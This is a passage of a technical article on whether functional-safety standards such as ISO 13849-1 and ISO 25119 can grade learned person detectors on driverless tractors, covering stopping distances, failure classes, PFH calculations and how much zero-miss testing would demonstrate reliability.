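# Functional-safety reliability methods for machine-learned perception in agricultural and other field robots

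## Detecting people from a driverless field machine

A driverless tractor has to detect a person in its path and stop before it reaches them. Safety engineers have long graded equipment that does a similar job on fixed machines, such as brake circuits and light curtains (rows of light beams across the opening of a press, which halt the press when a hand breaks a beam). They base the grade on how often the equipment's parts will fail in a dangerous way. Can the same methods grade a detector trained on photographs and mounted on a tractor?

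Engineers who apply industrial standards routinely assign probabilities to broken relays and dead sensors, and a trained network with fixed settings gives the same answer whenever it gets the same image. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws a slightly too sharp contrast between AI perception, which it describes as "inherently probabilistic", and industrial standards, which require deterministic behaviour. The difficulty concerns which failures the standards count and whether anyone can assign a stable probability to the rest.

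Farmers are already using driverless field machines. Quint Pottinger plants 2,000 acres of row crops in Kentucky with a driverless retrofit kit, a smaller tractor and an eight-row planter, as Morgan reported in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (2026). The manufacturer Agco has a kit that makes tillage tractors driverless, according to Mark's *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (2026).

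### One encounter at 5 metres per second

A hypothetical driverless tractor pulls a cultivator at 5 m/s (18 km/h). It carries six pairs of stereo cameras, the same number as John Deere's autonomous 8R, according to Power & Motion's *Perception Systems Guide the Path to a Fully Autonomous Tractor*. A stereo pair can measure distance because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one does. Ten times a second, the images go to a learned detector, which is a perception program (usually a neural network) trained on example data to recognise people or obstacles. When the detector reports a person in the tractor's path, a controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The cameras, detector, controller and brakes together perform a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure raises the risk of injury.

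If a worker is kneeling in the tractor's path, the detector must report the worker early enough for the tractor to stop. *Safety* (2025), a test procedure from Britain's Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), allows at most 0.5 seconds from detection to control action and specifies a final clearance of 300 mm. At 5 m/s, the tractor travels 2.5 m in that half second. If the brakes then slow it at an assumed 2.5 m/s², it needs another 5 m to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). With the clearance added, the detector has to report the worker from at least 7.8 m away. On wet soil, with an assumed deceleration of 1.5 m/s², this distance rises to 11.1 m.

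ARRNet's limits are meant for small robots that move at 0.5 to 1 m/s on firm, dry ground. A robot moving at 1 m/s with the same brakes as the tractor would need one metre to stop.

Detecting a person too late to stop is little better than not detecting them. If the detector reports the worker at 6 m on dry ground, the tractor still hits them at about 2.7 m/s. Reliability is therefore best measured per encounter, which is one occasion on which a person is in the zone where the machine must detect them and stop. Reliability texts call this a demand. A missed detection is an encounter in which the detector does not report the person in time to stop. Single images are a poor unit because they do not give independent chances of detection. If the cameras can resolve a person from 30 m, they take 44 sets of images before the tractor reaches the 7.8 m mark, but leaves that hide the worker in one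 set will probably hide them in the next.

On a factory machine, engineers do this calculation in the other direction. They use the standard ISO 13855, which, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains, relates the position of protective equipment to approach speed and stopping performance. From a person's walking speed and the time the press takes to stop, they work out how far away to mount the light curtain. On the tractor, engineers cannot fix the distance in advance, because it depends on how far away the detector recognises a person that day.

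### Why a field differs from a factory floor

KAN, the German commission in which employers, employees, governments and accident insurers agree positions on safety standards, pointed out in June 2025 that the danger zones of driverless farm machines are generally open to the public. Its position paper, *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), therefore calls for reliable detection of children and people with impaired ability as well as workers, and for test dummies that model adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, lying and kneeling. ARRNet specifies upright dummies 1.6 to 1.8 m tall, so passing its test gives no evidence that a robot can detect a crouching child. For camera systems, it also specifies light of 100 to 1,000 lux, which is far dimmer than a sunny field at noon.

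The background changes too. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, list soil conditions, crop types, growth stages and natural obstacles among the things that make farm settings hard to describe. A field that is bare earth in April may carry maize taller than an adult in August. Felske and colleagues also stress that a farm machine drives and works at the same time, and the work can obscure its cameras' view, as when a cultivator throws up dust from dry soil.

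Jean-Christophe Blaise of INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, discusses the driver's role in safety in KAN's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025). Technical measures have never fully prevented collisions between driven machines and people, so the driver is responsible for safe use. A driverless machine needs another way to prevent those collisions, and Blaise judges that safety scanners cannot cover every scenario. He would add organisational measures such as clear working areas, signs and training. These suit a warehouse better than a field beside a footpath, where a child may not have read the signs or had the training. KAN itself puts technical measures ahead of organisational ones, and judges the safety level of current driver-assistance systems insufficient for preventing such collisions.

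Remote staff do not replace the driver either, because they review images only after the tractor stops. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* describes how several people independently review the images from Deere's tractor and, if they agree that nothing was there, restart it in about 23 seconds. This review corrects false alarms but does not help a person the detector missed.

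Manufacturers can narrow the problem by setting operating limits, the stated conditions under which a machine may run without a driver (also called the operational design domain). The example tractor might be limited to working in daylight, with no rain and no crop above knee height. Agriculture had no standardised way of writing such limits when Felske and colleagues proposed one.

### From a risk assessment to a required level

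Engineers determine how good the safety function has to be through a risk assessment, which they begin before designing the protection. They list the ways the machine could hurt someone and judge the severity, exposure and controllability of each under ISO 25119, the functional-safety standard for tractors and farm machinery, as summarised by the positioning-chip maker u-blox. If the tractor runs a person over, the severity is death. Exposure is how often people are in the path, which may be seldom on a large arable field and daily where pickers work. Controllability is whether anyone can still avert the harm once the danger has arisen. A driver often can. Without a driver, avoiding the harm depends on the person on the ground, and a toddler or a man asleep in the stubble will not move out of the way. Removing the driver therefore raises the level required of the safety function, even if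 nothing else about the tractor changes.

The result is a required agricultural performance level (AgPL). It corresponds to the performance level (PL) in ISO 13849-1, the general machinery standard. PLs run from a (lowest) to e (highest), and each corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure of a safety function per hour. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use a parallel grade, the safety integrity level (SIL).

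No table gives the required agricultural performance level (AgPL) for a driverless tractor. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) leaves the AgPL to machine-specific standards where those set one, and otherwise to the manufacturer. ISO's newer series on farm automation does not settle the level either. The final draft of its first part, *Agricultural machinery and tractors — Safety of partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery* (2024), contains general design principles and again leaves the detail to machine-specific standards. The data for choosing a level are also weak. Shutske notes in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that assessors usually estimate probabilities from past injuries and deaths, and that these records do not exist for new machines.

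Early attempts to set a required safety level differed widely. In *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016) used the hazard tables of a standard for personal-care robots and arrived at level e, the highest, for avoiding hazardous collisions, although that standard includes a caveat that sensing might not reach e. *Designing a perception system for safe autonomous operations in agriculture* (2019) aimed for at least the lowest level.

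The required level applies to the whole path from sensor input to control output, so the vision system has to meet it. Ingibergsson and colleagues also hypothesised that the level does not directly cover the detection algorithm. On their reading, it concerns whether the camera and software are working as they should, and how well the algorithm finds people is a separate matter of performance. They built two simple checks on this basis, one on the spread of brightness in the image and one on whether a known landmark appeared where it should. The checks caught a covered lens but missed some partly covered ones. If this reading is right, a tractor could meet the highest level and still run over a kneeling worker, because the level would not account for people the detector misses.

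### Training, testing and the confidence threshold

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes how developers produce a learned model. They collect data and, for a task like detecting people, label it, for instance by drawing a box around every person in thousands of field images. They choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the labels. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss. The developers then run the network on separate data not used in training and measure its error, called the generalisation error. If the error is too high, they collect more data or try a different model.

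Tests on the machine itself add some realism. In ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure* (2025), the robot stands still while testers place a person or an obstacle within range of its sensors and record whether and when it reports a detection. They repeat the test at other distances and angles, in different lighting, and with more or less of the person or obstacle hidden.

A detector's measured error rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. The operational profile is the relative frequency of the conditions and inputs that a system meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, treat it as a statistical picture of future operation. Suppose a detector misses 1 encounter in 1,000 on bare soil and 1 in 50 in standing maize. The same detector would miss about 1 in 345 overall if a tenth of encounters were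 in maize, and about 1 in 95 if half were.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a detector was trained or tested and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when a detector trained on spring images is used at harvest, or when one trained only on fields with brown soil is moved to a farm with red soil.

The network gives each candidate region of an image a confidence score, say between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold above which the machine treats the region as a person. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but causes more needless stops. The example tractor processes 216,000 stereo pairs an hour. If the detector wrongly reported a person in one pair out of every 10,000, and each error caused a stop, the tractor would stop about 22 times an hour. If each restart took 23 seconds, it would be idle for more than eight minutes an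 hour.

Needless stops can also reduce safety. Issa, a specialist, told AgUpdate that an operator who keeps going back to check on a halted tractor saves no time and might eventually turn the safety sensors off. Adding a separate short-range sensor does not remove the trade-off between missed obstacles and needless stops. In *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles*, Pan, Sotiriadis and colleagues (2025) note that such monitors can catch obstacles the main sensors miss but typically suffer from false positives. If the network gives a person a score near zero, no usable threshold will detect that person.

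### Three ways to fail

Under IEC 61508, a needless stop is a safe failure, and a failure that prevents the safety function from operating when someone needs it is a dangerous failure, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Failures and Failure Classification*. Dangerous outcomes on the tractor can have three different origins.

A random hardware failure is a component breaking at an unpredictable time, but at a rate engineers can estimate. For example, months of vibration can crack a solder joint in the front camera, which then keeps sending its last good image of an empty field. A manufacturer with ten thousand of these cameras in service can't predict which will fail next, but it can estimate how many will fail this year. A second camera, or a check that the image keeps changing, helps guard against this failure.

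A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, software or specification, and recurs whenever the same conditions occur. For example, if a programmer sets the stopping zone to the width of the tractor and forgets that the cultivator behind it is twice as wide, every tractor of that model endangers anyone standing clear of the wheels but in line with the cultivator. A spare computer running the same program would fail in the same way. The remedy is to change the design, which should stop the failure from recurring.

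A performance insufficiency produces a wrong result even though nothing is broken. For example, a child crouches at the edge of the maize with a few patches of jacket showing between the leaves. The cameras work and the program runs as written, but the network gives the patches a low score. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards from systems free of hardware and software faults, lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes, and names machine learning as a field where such causes matter.

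A run-time monitor helps with some of these cases. It judges during operation whether the detector is trustworthy, and stops or slows the machine if not. MIRMI's *ICRA 2025* (2025), from a robotics institute in Munich, describes a model that recognises image-quality problems on autonomous tractors with about 98% accuracy in predefined hazardous scenarios. But the picture of the crouching child may be sharp, in which case an image-quality check would find no problem.

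ISO concedes that the overlooked child could be interpreted as a systematic failure, with some justification, since the same image will produce the same miss every time. But the remedy is different. An engineer can find the wrong width in the program and correct it, whereas no such line of code causes the miss. Nobody can list all the views that would cause it, and retraining on more pictures of half-hidden children may fix detection in this view but make it worse in another.

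Whether a failure is classified as random or systematic determines whether it counts toward the failure rate. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committees that wrote the functional-safety standards included only random failures in the probabilistic analysis because they reasoned that a design change could permanently fix a systematic one. Lundteigen and Rausand add that manufacturers' failure rates therefore cover mainly random hardware failures, and that users often experience higher rates than manufacturers suggest. If a tractor's failure to detect a child is classified as systematic, the tractor's PFH does not include it.

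Lundteigen and Rausand note one argument for assigning a probability to a systematic failure. Such a failure needs a pre-existing fault and a condition that triggers it, so if the condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failure is random too. For the tractor, this would be the probability that an encounter presents a view on which the detector fails, and it would hold only while the operational profile stayed the same.

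## How machinery standards calculate a failure rate

Engineers calculate the PFH of a safety function from the failure rates of its parts, how those parts work together and the checks the machine runs on itself, rather than by running machines and counting failures. ISO 13849-1, whose fourth edition came out in 2023, sets out the calculation in steps. The standard mainly addresses stationary machinery but also expressly covers mobile machines, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers.

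### The required level in ISO 13849-1

Designers first specify the safety function. For the example tractor, a person in the stopping zone triggers it, and the tractor has to halt within a stated response time. The designers also record how often they expect people to trigger the function and under what conditions the tractor may restart. Under requirements that DGUV lists as new in 2023, designers must give users as little motive as possible to defeat a safety function, so needless stops count against a design. They must also limit remote access so that it cannot endanger an unnoticed person in the hazard zone, which could happen when staff restart a tractor from camera images.

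Three ratings then determine the required level. Severity is slight or serious, where serious means death or an injury that does not normally heal. Exposure is seldom or frequent. Avoidance is possible under certain conditions or scarcely possible. If the injury is serious, exposure is seldom and avoidance is possible, the level is c, and each worse rating for exposure or avoidance raises it by one. In *Machine Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) assigns level d to a circular saw behind a door. The blade can kill, and operators often open the door to clear out shavings, but they can see the blade and have room to step back.

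For the tractor, severity is rated serious. The 2023 edition gives designers more guidance on avoidance than before. It counts avoidance as "scarcely possible" if the danger arises too fast, there is no room to get away, or people cannot easily perceive the danger. A worker kneeling with their back to a tractor moving at 5 m/s meets at least one of these conditions. The required level is then d in a field where people are rarely present and e where pickers work every day.

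The standard assumes by default that the hazardous event will occur, but DGUV explains that designers can lower the level by one step if they justify and document a low probability of that event. The new edition no longer describes how to estimate this probability. Driverless tractors have a short accident record or none, so the estimate depends a good deal on the manufacturer's judgement.

### From parts to PFH

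Next the designers choose an architecture from the standard's five categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, meaning one path from sensor through computer to brake. Category 2 adds equipment that tests this channel. Categories 3 and 4 have two channels, so that one can stop the machine if the other has failed. Category 4 must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults. Category 1 relies on well-tried components, and the 2023 edition excludes complex components from these, so a camera with an image-processing computer is unlikely to qualify.

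To calculate a channel's mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD), engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of its parts and take the reciprocal. For parts that wear with use, they start from the number of cycles after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. Lundteigen gives the example of a contactor, a heavy-duty electrical switch, for which this number is 2 million. Its MTTFD is 57 years if it switches once a minute for 16 hours a day, and almost 55,000 years if it switches once a day. The 55,000-year figure expresses how rarely such contactors fail within their useful life, not how long one is expected to last. The calculation assumes that someone replaces them before they wear out. An MTTFD of 3 to 10 years counts as low, 10 to 30 as medium and 30 to 100 as high.

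Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the machine's own checks find. The standard classes DC below 60% as none, 60 to 90% as low, 90 to 99% as medium and 99% or more as high. Designers have to derive DC from an analysis of how each part can fail. DC also depends on how often the checks run. In an example DGUV gives for some methods that compare signals, a check has to run at least monthly to be credited with 99%, and one that runs less than once a year gets no credit.

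A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause breaks both channels, such as a voltage surge that destroys both computers. Designers go through a checklist of countermeasures, such as shielding and surge protection. The simplified method of ISO 13849-1 then assumes that 2% of dangerous failures affect both channels at once. This 2% does not cover rain that obscures the view of both cameras, because the cameras themselves still work.

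Engineers use these inputs to find the PFH, either in a table in the standard or with a formula. If the safety function has several subsystems in series, they add the subsystems' PFH values. According to Lundteigen, the total corresponds to a performance level as follows.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one failure in | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none |
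| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | 3 |

To reach the level, a design must have a low enough PFH and also meet the rules on categories, systematic failures and software.

### What ISO 25119 does differently

Under ISO 25119, designers of farm machinery rate the same three factors, severity, exposure and controllability, on finer scales. ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2018), a draft of the part on risk analysis, grades severity from S0 (first aid at most) to S3 (survival uncertain, or severe disability). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3. Together, the three ratings determine the required agricultural performance level (AgPL), from a to e, or show that ordinary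 quality management is enough. The third edition, published in 2019, keeps these steps for classifying harm and exposure.

Exposure can be hard to rate because duration and frequency can give different ratings. Suppose people are in the tractor's path for three minutes of every ten-hour working day. That is 0.5% of the time, which gives a rating of E2, but it happens in almost every operation, which gives E4. The first edition of ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2010) called for the higher rating. The later draft called for the "most appropriate" one, which gives a manufacturer room to choose the lower.

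A driverless tractor has no operator to avert harm, so its controllability rating depends only on bystanders. C1 means that people avert the harm in more than 99% of cases, and C2 that they do so in more than 90%. C3 means that the typical operator or bystander generally cannot avoid it. A driver who would brake in time in 95 out of 100 such situations therefore gives C2. The 2010 edition referred to a "properly trained operator", and the later draft refers to a typical operator, trained where practicable.

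Children and people with impaired ability, whom KAN has in mind, and workers wearing ear protection may not hear a tractor coming and step aside. This weakens any argument that the typical bystander would. If such people make up more than a tenth of those in the tractor's path, and few of them avoid it, the manufacturer cannot claim even C2. Fences or warning signs cannot improve the rating, because designers following the draft judge controllability without additional safety precautions.

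ISO 25119 also makes software a more visible part of the grade. The AgPL depends on the hardware category, the MTTFD, the diagnostic coverage and a software requirement level, which sets how strict the development rules are. According to the draft, a higher hardware category may allow a lower software level. This trade is doubtful for a learned detector, since two copies of the same network given the same scene will tend to miss the same child. The category names also have different meanings in the two standards. Category 1 has medium diagnostic coverage in ISO 25119 and none in ISO 13849-1.

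### IEC 61508 and IEC 62061

IEC 61508 is the general functional-safety standard for electrical and programmable systems in any industry, with four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery and stops at SIL 3. Manufacturers may choose between IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1. Both apply to functions that people need more than once a year, and ISO 13849-1 refers designers to IEC 61508 for anything rarer. On a remote field, a person might well step into a tractor's path less than once a year. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current text of IEC 62061, lets designers treat a function needed this rarely as a frequently used one if someone activates it at least once a year.

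### Two channels worked through

Suppose the example tractor has two channels, each with its own cameras, computer and brake valve, and each with an MTTFD of 30 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so the dangerous failure rate λ of a channel is 1 / (30 × 8,760), or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Of a thousand such channels, about 33 would fail dangerously in a year. Diagnostic coverage DC is 90%, the common-cause share β is 2%, and the working life T is 20 years, or 175,200 hours. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on PFH formulas, gives these values of β and T as the fixed values behind the simplified method of ISO 13849-1.

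IEC 62061 has a simplified formula for two identical channels with diagnostics:

PFH = (1 − β)² × λ² × [DC × t + (1 − DC) × T] + β × λ

The part with (1 − DC) × T covers the case where one channel fails unnoticed and the other fails later. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that a first failure occurs at the rate 2λ because either channel can fail first. The checks miss a fraction 1 − DC of these failures, here a tenth. On average, a hidden failure happens halfway through the tractor's life, which leaves T/2 for the second channel to fail at the rate λ. Multiplying 2λ × (1 − DC) × λ × T/2 gives λ² × (1 − DC) × T. The factor (1 − β)² excludes failures that hit both channels at once. With the example's values, this part comes to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

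The part with DC × t covers failures that the checks find. Such a failure leaves the tractor with a single working channel only until the next check, where t is the time between checks. If the checks run every hour, this part adds about 10⁻¹¹ per hour, which is negligible. The last term, β × λ, is the rate at which one cause breaks both channels, and it equals 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The total is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 3 million hours, which is within level d. A single channel without diagnostics would have a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about twelve times as high. Lundteigen's table for ISO 13849-1 also puts a Category 3 design with medium diagnostic coverage and a high MTTFD at level d.

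However, the grade depends on what the machine is assumed to do when the checks find a failure. Lundteigen also gives a simpler two-channel formula, which leaves out every failure that the checks detect, on the grounds that the machine then stops by itself. With the same parts, it gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is level e. If the machine does not stop, Lundteigen advises counting all dangerous failures in both channels. That gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or level c, although the approximation is too pessimistic at such high rates. The IEC formula gives a result in between because it leaves out the first failure if the checks detect it, but counts any dangerous failure of the second channel.

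For a tractor, which can usually stop in a field without harm, Lundteigen's assumption is often reasonable. It requires checks that still work after one channel has failed, and a check that compares the two channels may not work then. ISO acknowledges that the methods in the two standards usually give somewhat different values, and that the IEC equations are in some cases very conservative for two channels with tests.

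### A network that overlooks half the people

Suppose someone replaces the tractor's network with one that misses half the people. The cameras, computers and valves break as often as before, so λ is still 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The checks still find 90% of the breakdowns, and β and T don't change. The PFH is therefore still 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the range of level d.

The diagnostics would not detect the difference. A check for a frozen image passes because the image is changing, and a comparison between the channels passes because both run the same network and both classify the field as empty.

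The calculated PFH does not show how often the detector misses people. If a person is in the tractor's path once in every 100 hours of work, a detector that misses half of these people produces 0.005 missed detections per hour. This is about 16,000 times the calculated PFH and 50 times the upper limit of level a. To keep missed detections within level d at this rate of encounters, the detector would have to miss fewer than 1 person in 10,000.

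The omission hardly matters for a light curtain. The beams are closer together than a hand is thick, so a hand that reaches through has to interrupt one. If every part works, the curtain detects the hand, so the rate at which parts fail is close to the rate at which the whole function fails. A learned detector has no such guarantee and can fail to detect a hand even when every part works.

The omission of detection performance from ISO 25119 seems deliberate. The introduction to the 2010 edition excludes the "nominal performance level" of electronic systems for active and passive safety, which is how well such a system does its job when nothing has gone wrong. The later draft covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. This supports the reading of Ingibergsson and colleagues that a performance level under the standard does not directly cover how well the algorithm finds people.

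ISO 13849-1 requires at least a functional test of every safety function, whatever its category. A few trials with a dummy would expose a detector that misses half the people, although its PFH would not reveal the problem. But a short test catches only gross failures. A detector that misses 1 person in 50, independently each time, would pass ten trials in a row about four times out of five.

### Software has rules in place of a rate

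The standards treat software faults as systematic failures and try to prevent them by setting requirements for the development process. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes IEC 61508 as having two principles: an engineering process for finding and removing design errors, and a probabilistic analysis of failures. Software falls under the engineering process, so ISO's 2026 report on PFH formulas leaves the software requirements to ISO 13849-1 itself.

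Designers can address electromagnetic interference, another systematic cause, without calculating a failure rate. One option DGUV describes is a list of 23 protective measures, such as shielding and filters, each worth 10 to 30 points. A two-channel design passes with 280 points. The score shows that the designers have done what experienced engineers consider sufficient, but not how often interference will disable the machine.

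Software developers usually follow the V-model. They write down what the program must do, divide it into modules, specify each module and then write the code. They then test in the opposite order, first the modules against their specifications and then the whole program against its requirements. Someone reviews the result of each stage. The measures become stricter with the required level, though developers of a design with two diverse channels may use the measures for one level lower. IEC 62061 has similar rules for simpler software and refers developers to IEC 61508 for the rest. Developers who follow the rules may use the program in a function of the required level without assigning the code a failure rate.

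This approach is reasonable for a program that compares a speed with a limit. The specification fits on a page, a reviewer can check the code against it line by line, and a tester can try values around the limit. The approach fails for a trained network in several ways. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so either the existing rules apply to a network unchanged or they don't apply to it.

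Developers can write "report every person in the stopping zone" in a specification, but they cannot write down which combinations of pixel values are a person half hidden by maize. They supply labelled images instead, and the network's behaviour follows from those images and the training method. Mohseni and colleagues write that this can leave a mismatch between what the designers wanted and what the model learned. For example, a network might rely on the bright jackets that most people in the training images wore. The tractor would then be dangerous to anyone in a brown coat, even though nothing in the specification was wrong.

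Reviewing the code against the specification fails for a related reason. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it can be correct. But whether the tractor stops depends on the numbers set in training, often millions of them, and a reviewer cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. Some methods show which parts of an image influenced a result. According to Mohseni and colleagues, developers use these mainly to improve their networks, and nobody has shown that the methods are complete enough to provide the traceability that a safety assessment needs.

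Software testing rules are also less useful for neural networks. Safety standards for software commonly call for a measure of coverage, such as the share of program statements or branches that the tests have run, because an untested branch may hide a fault. But a single image can run nearly all of a network's code, so developers reach full coverage almost at once and learn very little from it. They also generally cannot prove mathematically that a large network behaves correctly for all inputs, because there are far too many possible images.

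About 40% of the software methods in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, did not apply to machine-learned components, according to a 2017 assessment by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki cited by Mohseni and colleagues. The figure is only a rough guide to ISO 13849-1 or ISO 25119, because the assessment covers cars and treats the network as a single software unit. Most of the methods do apply. Developers can still control versions, document their tools, test the program that runs the network, and treat each retraining as a modification that needs fresh validation. They can build the rest of the software, such as the part that turns "person at 9 m" into a brake command, entirely by the ordinary rules.

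The requirements that cannot be applied to a learned detector are the ones that best justified omitting a failure rate for software. A complete specification and a review against it gave people a reason to believe that few faults remained. Lundteigen suggests that IEC 62061 excludes SIL 4 mainly because systematic failures would make the very low failure rates that level requires hard to achieve. The same concern applies to a learned detector at much lower SILs. If nobody can specify or review its behaviour, following the remaining rules gives little reason to think that its misses are rarer than its hardware failures. IEC TS 62998, on safety-related sensors, and newer documents on AI address parts of this gap.

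### What the hardware calculation is still good for

The PFH is still useful for a tractor with a learned detector, because even a network that never overlooks anyone cannot stop the tractor if the camera has frozen, the computer has crashed or the brake valve has stuck. The rates of these failures add to the rate of the detector's misses. At a PFH of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 tractors running all year round would have about three dangerous hardware failures a year, and retraining the network would not prevent them. Manufacturers need to know the PFH because the total rate of dangerous failures cannot fall below it, however good the detector is.

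The method's assumptions also hold reasonably well for these parts. ISO's formulas require the rates to be constant, but according to the report this does not significantly reduce their precision. The calculation does not depend on how the detector recognises people, and it also helps designers decide where to spend money. In the example, three quarters of the PFH comes from one channel failing unnoticed before the other. Raising diagnostic coverage from 90% to 99% would cut that part to a tenth and bring the total down to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, at the border of level e.

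On a farm machine, vibration, dust and high-pressure washing can make a camera fail sooner than its data sheet suggests. Engineers can account for this by recording failures in the field. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 now lists reliable field data from similar applications as a possible source for the MTTFD when manufacturers' figures and the standard's own methods are not available.

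## How much testing would show that a detector is reliable enough

A detector can miss a child even when no part has broken, so engineers have to measure its miss rate by counting misses. Testers can put dummies in the tractor's path, or the manufacturer can monitor its machines at work and record every miss. A detector good enough to use will rarely miss anyone in a test of practical length, so the manufacturer needs to know what it can conclude from a test with no misses.

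### What a test without misses proves

If a detector misses people at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a miss is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT reaches ln 20, or about 3. After T hours without a miss, the manufacturer can rule out rates above 3/T per hour at 95% confidence, because a detector with a higher rate would pass the same test less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/T per hour.

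If the detector misses a person with probability p, the chance of n encounters in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. To rule out with 95% confidence a detector that misses 1 person in 50, testers need 149 encounters without a miss.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples, 3 and 4.6, for any software whose use meets a list of strict conditions.

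### The example tractor in hours and encounters

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the detector has at most 10⁻⁶ missed detections per hour, the upper limit of level d for hardware failures. For 95% confidence, it needs about 3 million hours of testing without a miss. A fleet of 1,000 tractors, each working 500 hours a year, would take about six years to accumulate those hours. Reaching 99% confidence would take about nine years.

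At one encounter per 100 hours, this target equals one miss in 10,000 encounters. The formula then requires about 30,000 encounters without a miss, as many as 3 million hours of work would contain. The table applies the upper limit of each performance level to missed detections, at 95% confidence and with the same fleet and encounter rate.

| Level | Misses per hour, at most | Hours without a miss | Time for 1,000 tractors | Encounters without a miss |
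|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 300 |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 7 months | 3,000 |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 2 years | 10,000 |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6 years | 30,000 |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 60 years | 300,000 |

A test crew with a dummy can stage an encounter every five minutes instead of waiting 100 hours for each one. At that rate, 30,000 encounters take 2,500 hours, or about 313 eight-hour days. Butler and Finelli (1993) reach generally pessimistic conclusions in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, but they recognise an exception for systems that seldom get an input in use. Testers can establish a very low hourly failure rate for such a system if they can supply inputs much faster in a test.

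The advantage shrinks as people are in the tractor's path more often. If pickers are in its path once an hour, the same hourly target allows one miss in a million encounters. The crew would then have to stage 3 million encounters, which would take 250,000 hours.

The detector also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that misses exactly 1 person in 10,000 will get through 30,000 encounters without a miss only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it can miss no more than about 1 in 285,000.

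### When the detector misses someone during the test

A detector that misses once can still be shown to meet the target, but the test must run longer. If testers expect m misses on average, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which is 5% when m is 4.74. The manufacturer therefore needs 4.74 million hours, or about 47,400 encounters, with no more than one miss. With two misses it needs 6.3 million hours, which would take the fleet more than twelve years.

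Testers have to decide in advance when to stop. If they extend the test after every miss until the total looks good enough, they give a poor detector several chances to pass, and the true confidence is below 95%. BSI's *Reliability testing compliance tests for constant failure rate and constant failure intensity* provides several test plans, including a sequential one with set limits for accepting or rejecting early. All assume a constant failure rate unless the standard states otherwise.

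### What the count assumes

The calculation holds if the encounters are independent, the probability of a miss is constant, the test has the same mix of conditions as later use, the detector stays unchanged, and testers notice every miss.

Independence means that one result does not help to predict the next. Driving at the same dummy in the same place a hundred times breaks this assumption and is little better than doing it once. If a crew reached 30,000 encounters by repeating 300 scenes a hundred times each, and all repeats of a scene gave the same result, the test would rule out only miss probabilities above 1 in 100. Memory can also link one encounter to the next in a detector that follows people from image to image. Ladkin and Littlewood accept programs with memory if they return to a known starting state after each demand. The whole sequence of images in an encounter then counts as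 one input.

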